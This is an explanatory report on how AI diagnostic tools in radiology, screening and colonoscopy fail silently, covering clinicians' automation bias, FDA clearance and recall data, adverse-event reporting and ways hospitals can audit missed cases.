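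Confidence was the most reliable sign of an error in this study, but it was only modestly reliable. Of the findings the networks reported, 47 to 66% were false alarms, and the AUC for detecting these was between 0.61 and 0.69. Missed findings were easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.84, because many had scores just below the threshold.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested heatmaps, which many tools display to show the parts of an image that most affected the result. They are meant to help a doctor notice when the tool has relied on an area that makes no sense. Adding a measure of how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest raised the AUC for detecting errors by at most about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made error detection worse for one network. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its heatmap looks as reasonable as a correct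 result's.

Some developers train the model to defer by adding "pass to a human" as a third possible answer, with a penalty for using it. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such models with five other confidence methods on retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. One of the two learned to defer mainly the photographs with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Monte Carlo dropout, the best method in the benchmark by Bungert and colleagues, was the worst of the five here, and its accuracy fell as it deferred more cases. With several methods, a tiny change in the cut-off could make the system defer everything. On photographs from a camera that was not in the training data, all the models classified so poorly that testing deferral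 was pointless.

### Error signals inside the model

A softmax score compresses everything a network has extracted from an image into one number. Shin and Kim designed CANARY to recover some of the information this discards. It takes the features from the network's second-to-last layer and removes the combinations that vary most between images, because softmax already reflects those. It then measures how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training images of the same class, and combines this distance with the softmax score. The combination did at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual photographs, none of them medical. The gains were small where softmax already worked well, with the AUC rising by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of one network.

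In September 2026, Ma, Peng and colleagues reported a larger improvement for models that outline tumours on scans, in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here, 1,536 for each of six layers). Some features matched anatomical structures or tumours, and two radiologists agreed with a sample of these labels. When an outline was badly wrong, fewer features were active, and their activity was weaker. Ma and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from these features whether an outline had failed.

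This detector, developed on prostate scans from three Dutch centres, had an AUC of 0.74 for detecting failures in a separate collection of 158 scans. Four scores computed from the model's output did no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53.

This is a real advance for an unseen dataset, where output scores often fail, but 0.74 is far from reliable. Catching 95% of the failures would mean also flagging 64% of the good outlines. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the detector was trained on labelled failures and the four rival scores were not. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with dropout or ensembles. The outlines were often poor, scoring about 50 out of 100 for overlap with the experts' outlines in one set of tests, so the signal may be weaker in a model that seldom fails. A hospital would also need a new set of autoencoders for each type of cancer.

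The detector can automatically correct some errors by deleting the parts of an outline that look like mistakes, which removes false tumours. It cannot add a tumour that the model missed, so a human would still need to look at the scan to correct a wrong all-clear.

Internal signals can also contain shortcuts. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The classifier for a model called Lingshu had an AUC of 0.79 on one set of X-rays but only 0.60 when patients with a chest drain were excluded, so it was partly detecting the drain. On a second set of X-rays the AUC was 0.85, so the model's internal activity probably does contain some information about the lung itself.

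### The cost of flagging too much

As a tool defers more cases, each additional case is less likely to contain an error. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports that one classifier was right in 89.7% of cases. When it deferred the most uncertain 10%, its accuracy on the rest rose to 93.2%, and when it deferred 20%, to 95.1%. The table converts these figures into numbers of cases.

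| Per 1,000 skin lesions | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases passed to a doctor | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors among them | 0 | 42 | 64 |
| Errors that remain silent | 103 | 61 | 39 |

Deferring the first 100 lesions to a doctor catches 42 errors, and deferring the next 100 catches 22. After the doctor has looked at one lesion in five, 39 errors remain, and they are the ones in which the tool was most confident.

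Deferral looks efficient for that classifier because it was wrong about one time in ten. Screening is harder because errors are so rare. In the example with 10,000 people, the tool gave 9,455 clear results, twelve of them wrong. Suppose a confidence score flagged half of the twelve missed cancers and 20% of the correct results. Radiologists would have to read 1,895 more mammograms to find six cancers, or one in every 316. That is a lower rate than the one in 167 among all the women screened, which would make it harder for radiologists to stay alert to the flag.

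A stricter cut-off also reduces the amount of work the tool saves, which was the reason for buying it. In the Dutch study, radiologists would still have read about 62% of the mammograms. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. Sending their mammograms to a radiologist is the cautious choice, but a programme with many such women would save less work than average.

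## Do clinicians catch the errors that the model does not flag?

Clinicians catch some of the errors that the model does not flag, but experiments suggest that they catch fewer after seeing its answer than they would alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces this idea to aviation research, which described the same problem in people working with automated systems.

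### Automation bias and complacency

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without looking further, leads to two kinds of mistake. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice, and an omission error by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. A radiologist who misses a tumour after the tool has cleared the mammogram makes an omission error, and may do so without deciding to trust the tool.

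Automation complacency is a loss of watchfulness over a system that usually works. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine reports a case as normal. One likely reason is that a mark on an image gives the reader a spot to check, while a normal result leaves the whole image to search. Krieger (2026), in *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI*, warns that a "low risk" label can end the search for a diagnosis too early, and that everyone may assume somebody else has checked.

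Disagreeing with a tool also takes more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A radiologist who overrules a negative result has to call the woman back for more tests, which usually find nothing.

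### Hundreds of correct results between errors

In the earlier screening example, 12 of the tool's 9,455 clear results were wrong, or 1 in 788. A radiologist who reads the cleared mammograms therefore sees an average of 787 correct results for every wrong one. The chance of meeting no errors at all among *n* clear results is

P(no errors) = (1 − 1/788)*ⁿ*

If 1 in 788 clear results is wrong, the chance of no errors is 88% in 100 results, 50% in 546 and 28% in 1,000. Reading 788 mammograms takes about five and a half hours at 25 seconds each, a typical reading time in one recent experiment. Real tools have similar error rates. Imaging Technology News (2025) gives a negative predictive value of 99.8% for the tool in the Los Angeles study, so about 1 in 500 of its clear results was wrong.

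The radiologist usually doesn't find out when the tool makes an error. It seems to her to have been right every time, so her trust in it grows even when it is wrong.

Most of this trust is reasonable, since a radiologist who agreed with every clear result would be right 99.87% of the time. But she would miss all twelve of the cancers she is employed to catch.

### Experiments with images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

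| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, which helped readers, instead of with unaided reading. A suggestion also sways a grade on a scale more easily than a decision about whether a woman needs more tests.

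In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the tool.

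If radiologists reacted the same way to the twelve cancers the tool missed in the screening example, they would find eight or nine without the tool's answer and four or five with it.

The readers handled the tool's false alarms much better. On 14 mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three marks, which the tool had scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the tool, and two did so with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers spent the least time on cases without any marks, a median of 25 seconds compared with 34 for cases with four or more.

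On the cancers the tool had missed, eye tracking recorded only slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) when readers used the tool, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it. Such a small drop seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so the readers may have looked at some tumours and dismissed them.

Only ten readers took part, and all of them read without the tool first, so something else may have changed between the two rounds. The tool was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Readers who noticed this would have had good reason to distrust it, but they would have no such reason with a tool that errs once in 788 clear results. On the other hand, no patient's health depended on the test, and readers may take more care when a patient could be harmed.

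Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect in pathology, where the task was to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Twenty-eight experts assessed 20 images alone, then again with AI predictions after a two-week break. Their estimates improved overall, but in about 7% of consultations they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6 to 11%. The 7% rate is much lower than the loss in the mammogram study, partly because the mammogram figure counts only cases where the tool was wrong.

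Time pressure made the pathologists rely more heavily on the tool, and their errors were larger when they followed it. They did not give up correct judgements more often under time pressure. More experienced pathologists, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the tool less.

### Experiments with language models

Language models give doctors a diagnosis and reasons in fluent prose, which can sound convincing even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

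The doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the score on each by about 28 points. The course did not prevent the problem. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it does not show whether the course helped.

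Doctors can also reach the same wrong answer as a model without seeing the model's output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and misled both the doctors and the software.

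With the suggestions visible, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. The consultations took 10.7% longer.

Doctors also pass over correct answers. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors ranked answers by how much they would rely on them. They gave the top rank to 27.4% of one reasoning model's wrong answers and withheld it from 52.9% of its right ones. For an agentic system, which works through a case in several steps, the figures were 23.9% and 4.6%. A lower rank may only mean that the doctor preferred another answer, not that they distrusted this one. Still, the doctors' trust in the first model was only weakly related to whether it was right.

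### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation might help a doctor spot an error by exposing the faulty step. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats produced no clear improvement.

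Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which could account for some of the gain. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

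The list of diagnoses clearly did harm. Radiologists who saw it followed the model's first choice 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. This is surprising because doctors routinely draw up such lists to stay open to other diagnoses, and a designer could easily have chosen the format as the safe one.

Explanations make doctors more confident. In a French survey that Krieger cites, 84% of cardiologists reported confidence in AI outputs that came with a rationale. This confidence is a reason for caution if the rationale does not also help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

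Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, according to RSNA. This could help with borderline cases, but in a silent failure the model gives its wrong output a high probability, so showing that number would reassure the doctor further.

A warning from a different model avoids that problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the mean rating from three language models of different families, shown with a green, amber or red light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

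The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A planted error may also be easier for other models to detect than a natural one. A case that leads ChatGPT to a wrong answer may do the same to the other three models, and the light would then be green.

### Does regular use erode skill?

A doctor who relies on a tool every day might become worse at finding what it misses. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the live video. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with the software and 40.4% without it.

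Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, doubts that AI alone explains the drop in detection. In comments quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, he suggests that extra workload lowered detection, as the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that he also questioned whether doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have behaved differently without the software they were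 used to.

Differences between the patients could also explain the drop. After AI was introduced, about half of the patients were examined with it, and the choice was not random. If doctors tended to use it for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. At least one other research group has reported steady detection with no sign of lost skill.

Even if doctors really had become worse at working without the tool, that would not directly show how many errors they miss while using it. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same doctors for longer and test them on cases the tool gets wrong.

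Professional concern goes beyond what this evidence shows. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked AI in diagnosis first among its patient safety concerns for 2026. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* lists overreliance, automation bias and weakened critical thinking among the reasons. *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, also from ECRI, explains that the organisation draws on published research, incident reports and questions from its clients. The ranking is a judgement about priorities and does not measure how many patients AI has harmed.

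### Why a reader and a tool can still do better together

A radiologist and a tool that miss different cancers can find more together than either finds alone. Suppose the radiologist in the screening example also has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and that her errors are independent of the tool's. She would find about ten of the twelve cancers the tool missed. But if the programme recalled every woman whom either of them flagged, false alarms would rise from 497 to about 970, so someone has to decide whom to recall when the two disagree.

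Real errors overlap more than this. The overlap was much larger between the heart attack model and the ECG experts than between the Korean breast cancer software and radiologists, so a second opinion helps less with the ECGs, however carefully the doctor reads them.

Some experiments with mammograms show a benefit even when the radiologist sees the tool's output from the start. In one described by RSNA, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and distinguished cancer from healthy tissue more accurately with AI. Reading each mammogram took about 30 seconds with or without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

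This is compatible with the British result, because a tool can help radiologists detect the many cancers it flags while making them more likely to miss the few it doesn't. In the screening example, radiologists would miss about four more cancers if their detection rate fell by 32 percentage points on the 12 cancers the tool misses. A gain of eight points on the 48 it flags would offset that. Radiologists in the MASAI trial, who saw the tool's scores, found more cancers at screening than pairs of radiologists without it, so the gains there probably outweighed the losses.

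When the tool is much better than the doctor, the doctor may make the pair less accurate than the tool alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In such cases, letting clinicians overrule the tool protects some patients from its errors but exposes others to errors the clinicians make.

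### Reading first, and what it costs

The way to protect a radiologist's judgement is to let her form it before she sees the tool's result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three uses of AI in screening. Only one of them, in which the tool reads independently in place of a second radiologist, keeps the result from her until she has decided. Triage reveals part of the result before then, and software that shows its findings as she reads reveals all of it.

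In a programme with two radiologists, independent reading by AI saves one radiologist's time, except when the two readings disagree. Where one radiologist reads each mammogram, it saves no time and adds a second look at the mammograms the tool flags. For the 10,000 women in the example, a first reading at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. Looking again at all 545 flagged mammograms for 34 seconds each adds about five hours, though real disputes would take longer to settle. Rule-out software such as Vara's saves far more time, but it removes the human judgement that independent reading is meant to protect.

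The same person can also read first and consult the tool afterwards. In an essay for *Time*, Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend this order for a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. A team at Duke University found that the tool helped expert radiologists but also mistook harmless blurs for disease. This order is hardly possible in colonoscopy, where the software marks the video while the doctor examines the patient.

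*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who answered before seeing an AI's analysis with doctors who saw the analysis first, using written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. The 70 American doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the analysis first. The 688 seconds rose to 723 when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

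Reading first did not improve the average score. This is unsurprising because the AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, and relying on an accurate tool usually helps. The trial included no planted errors in the AI's analysis, so it could not measure how many more such errors doctors catch when they have already committed to an answer.

The doctors' answers also influenced the model. When doctors answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who has overlooked a disease could then receive what looks like a second opinion but largely repeats her own. To get two separate opinions, a hospital has to hide the doctor's answer from the software as well as the software's from the doctor.

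## Do regulators and hospitals find out when a tool fails silently?

Regulators and hospitals mostly find out about failures that affect many patients at once, or that end with a patient coming back ill. They seldom learn of a single missed cancer. Regulators can look for weaknesses when they review a tool before sale, but afterwards they depend largely on reports from manufacturers and users. Hospitals can run their own checks on a tool, but the method that finds the most misses can take years.

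### Clearance by similarity

Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must be about as safe and effective as the old. Manufacturers of diagnostic software usually submit test results, such as how well the software classified old scans with known diagnoses. They do not have to try the software on new patients first. A device with no predicate needs a stricter review called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

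Knowing that a tool is equivalent to an older device is little help in predicting which patients it will miss. Two tools can each find 80% of cancers but miss cancers in different women, and comparing their averages would not reveal this. Small losses can also add up. If each tool could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still pass, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five generations. That example is hypothetical, but Lunde warns that gaps in evidence do pass down chains of predicates, many of which never had rigorous clinical testing.

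*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The FDA had cleared 877 of them through 510(k). The records included a report of a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), a statement that there was no such study for 218 (24.1%), and neither for 180 (19.9%). About half of the 505 reports did not give the study's design. Of the rest, 193 studies were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials.

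Only 183 of the 505 records with a study reported the device's sensitivity. Some devices don't need a sensitivity figure because they only sharpen images or measure organs. For many of the others, a hospital could not learn from the public record what share of sick patients the tool would miss. Results were available by sex for 145 devices and by age for 117, so a weakness in one group would seldom have shown up. The FDA may have seen more than it published, so these figures show only what a buyer can check.

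### What recalls reveal

A recall does not always take a product off the market. Often the manufacturer corrects the software and hospitals carry on using it.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events, so some wrong results are detected. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The difference may be partly due to the age of the AI devices, since one cleared in 2023 had not had time for a late recall.

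Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical testing was one of the main causes of recalls, and said of such testing that "it's not required, and so people don't do it".

A later study makes that link look weaker, although the raw figures do show a difference. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues.

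| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features, missing study information raised the risk of recall by a factor of only 1.39. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. They still counted this as an increased risk because their rule required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. Hardware mattered much more, as manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so hardware differences could explain part of their result.

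Stand-alone software may have a low recall rate because it has no parts that wear out and so has fewer faults, or because its faults are harder to notice. A scanner that stops halfway through an examination draws a complaint the same day, but software that wrongly clears a patient seems to be working normally. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so a company could have fixed a diagnostic fault without the fix appearing in either study.

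### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's main law for these tools is the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021. It requires most software that informs a diagnosis to have a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body, before it can carry a CE mark. The manufacturer must also keep collecting evidence about the product after sale. Outsiders have trouble checking how well this works because Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices like the FDA's, as Windecker and colleagues point out.

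The EU's AI Act will add further duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. Record-keeping could help most with silent failures, because nobody can compare a tool's answer with a later diagnosis unless the answer was saved. But these duties do not yet apply to diagnostic tools. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval to changes in the Act in June 2026. The deadlines for high-risk systems are now December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

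In Great Britain, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices after sale since 16 June 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, gives the date as 1 October 2024, but that is when a separate rule on medical radiation took effect. That rule makes hospitals keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images, including the version in use and the year they installed it, so an investigator can at least find out which version was running when a patient got a wrong result.

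### Why few misses reach the FDA

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

Before anyone can report a missed cancer, a doctor has to trace it back to the earlier result and suspect the tool. In the screening example above, the twelve women whose cancers the tool missed might go to twelve different doctors over two or three years. Each doctor would see one cancer that appeared after a clear mammogram, which also happens without AI.

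Even a doctor who traced the missed cancer to the tool might not have a malfunction to report. A tool with 80% sensitivity is expected to miss about 12 of 60 cancers, so one miss is within the error rate the manufacturer stated. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about probabilities. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that case whether the tool was wrong. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong with it. But reports to the FDA describe one patient at a time, so no single report would show the pattern.

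Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process. A machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of them. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table account for only 82%. Only two reports carry the FDA's code for software that triages radiology scans.

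Triage software must miss things more often than so few reports suggest. A large number of reports may reflect a more diligent manufacturer rather than a bad product. Many complaints about the glucose monitor turned out to involve mistakes by users, one of whom had used an expired test strip.

One of the reports shows how a false negative can be discovered. In January 2019, a hospital patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a heart scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow. The patient later had severe chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors sent the patient for an urgent procedure to examine the heart's arteries. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not the software. Without the chest pain, there might have been no second scan and no report.

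Many reports contain too little information to judge. All 943 omitted the event's location, and almost a third omitted its date. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They could not tell whether AI had contributed to the event in 148 of them (34.5%), and judged that it might have in 108 (25.2%).

Near misses also seem to go unreported. Sebin and Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described an error that somebody caught in time, whereas in most safety work near misses far outnumber injuries. A radiologist who overrules a wrong result has little reason to report it, although that report would be the earliest warning available.

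Even when an injury is obvious, reports to the FDA may not establish its cause. Reuters describes two stroke victims who sued over TruDi, a system that guides surgeons' instruments, alleging that its AI had contributed to their injuries. TruDi's current owner answered that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". If the cause of a stroke during surgery can be disputed, it will be much harder to show that an AI tool missed a cancer that surfaces two years after a scan.

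Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that the reports are also a poor guide to recalls. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The manufacturers may have discovered those faults in their own tests, or the reports may have used names that the search missed.

Poor labelling makes such searches difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several countries' databases, which had no specific codes for AI and had to be searched in different ways. Some American health systems are adding an AI flag to their own incident forms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The flag makes staff reports easier to find, but it does not help find errors that staff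 have not noticed. The same limit applies to ECRI when it draws on hospitals' reports of AI errors.

### Watching for change

A hospital can check a tool without waiting for someone to report an error. The quickest way is to watch for drift, a gradual change in the data the tool receives or the results it gives. Software can compare this month's patients and images with those from a period when the tool worked well, looking at features such as age, scanner model and image brightness. Ordinary computer monitoring can't replace these checks. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that a model's performance can decline while its memory and processor use stay normal. They reviewed 44 studies of such safeguards in various fields and found that few had tested them in realistic use.

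Checking a tool's inputs for changes can show within days that errors have become more likely, because the check does not require the patients' diagnoses. It does not show whether the tool has missed a patient's disease.

Hospitals can also track how often the tool gives a positive result. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The AI tool's recall rate then tripled, flagging nearly half of all examinations. Staff noticed, and resetting the tool's threshold for the new images fixed the problem.

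A tool that flags too few patients is harder to spot. In the screening example, the tool flags 545 of 10,000 women, 48 of whom have cancer. If its sensitivity halved from 80% to 40% while its specificity stayed the same, it would find 24 cancers and miss 36, but the number of women it flags would fall only to 521. Chance alone typically moves the number flagged by about 23 in either direction. The programme would have to screen roughly 36,000 women before the expected drop was twice the usual random variation.

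The positive rate works better when the tool's scores shift for all patients. At a new hospital, one of the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested missed almost every case of fluid in the lungs, mostly because its threshold was unsuitable. Tracking the positive rate would probably have exposed that quickly, but it would not expose a tool that misses a rare subtype, because so few cases barely change the rate.

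Software updates can also change the tool itself. Sebin and Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had been updated. The Royal College describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules. When staff ran the same scans through both versions, the two disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size changed enough to alter the follow-up.

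The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes repeating this kind of check regularly with existing test data. This would be cheap and should catch updates that make a tool worse on the test cases. But a fixed set of scans cannot reveal changes in the hospital's patients or scanners, so the institute also proposes pooling results from many health systems.

### Comparing the tool with the radiologist

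To find the cases a tool missed, a hospital has to compare the tool's negative results with other evidence. The radiologist's report is the easiest to get and is usually available within hours or days.

The Royal College sets out two audits for a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the simple audit, staff collect all the X-rays that the tool flagged and check whether it was right. This measures false alarms, but a department could do it for years without finding a collapsed lung that the tool missed, because the audit excludes X-rays that the tool did not flag.

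In the more thorough audit, software searches all the radiology reports for mentions of a collapsed lung and compares them with the tool's results. An expert then reviews the cases where the report and the tool disagree. This finds the collapsed lungs that the tool missed but the radiologist reported. If both missed the collapsed lung, they agree, so the audit counts the case as a true negative.

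That blind spot grows if radiologists rely on the tool. In the British experiment by Taib and colleagues, when readers could see the tool's output, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. In an audit, each extra miss would raise the rate of agreement and make the tool look better. High agreement can therefore mean either that the tool is accurate or that radiologists have stopped checking it.

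Hospitals can reduce this problem by running the first audit before clinicians see the tool's results, as the Royal College suggests. The radiologists' reports are then independent of the tool. Repeating the audit after the tool goes live shows whether agreement has changed. In the Royal College's example, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits would prompt a closer look. A sudden fall might also need investigating.

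With rule-out software such as Vara's, no radiologist reads the cleared scans, so the hospital has no report to compare with the software's result unless it orders extra readings.

### Auditing a sample of clear results

One way to find silent failures is to pick scans at random from those the tool marked as clear and have a radiologist reread them without seeing the tool's answer. This can find a missed disease before the patient has symptoms, even if nobody suspects a problem. But misses are so rare that finding one can require rereading many scans.

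In the screening example, 12 of the 9,455 clear results are wrong. A random sample of 500 would take a radiologist about four hours at 30 seconds each, and would have a 52% chance of containing none of the 12. Finding no missed cancers in the sample would also prove little, because even if the tool cleared all 10,000 women without analyzing their mammograms, a sample of 500 would contain no cancers about one time in twenty.

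Even when the sample includes a missed cancer, the second radiologist may not see it, because many interval cancers are not visible on the screening mammogram.

If a hospital tried to catch more missed cases by sampling negative results with scores close to the threshold, it would find borderline errors but leave out most silent failures. Most of the blocked arteries that Queen of Hearts missed in Sweden, for example, had scores far below its threshold.

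### Working back from later diagnoses

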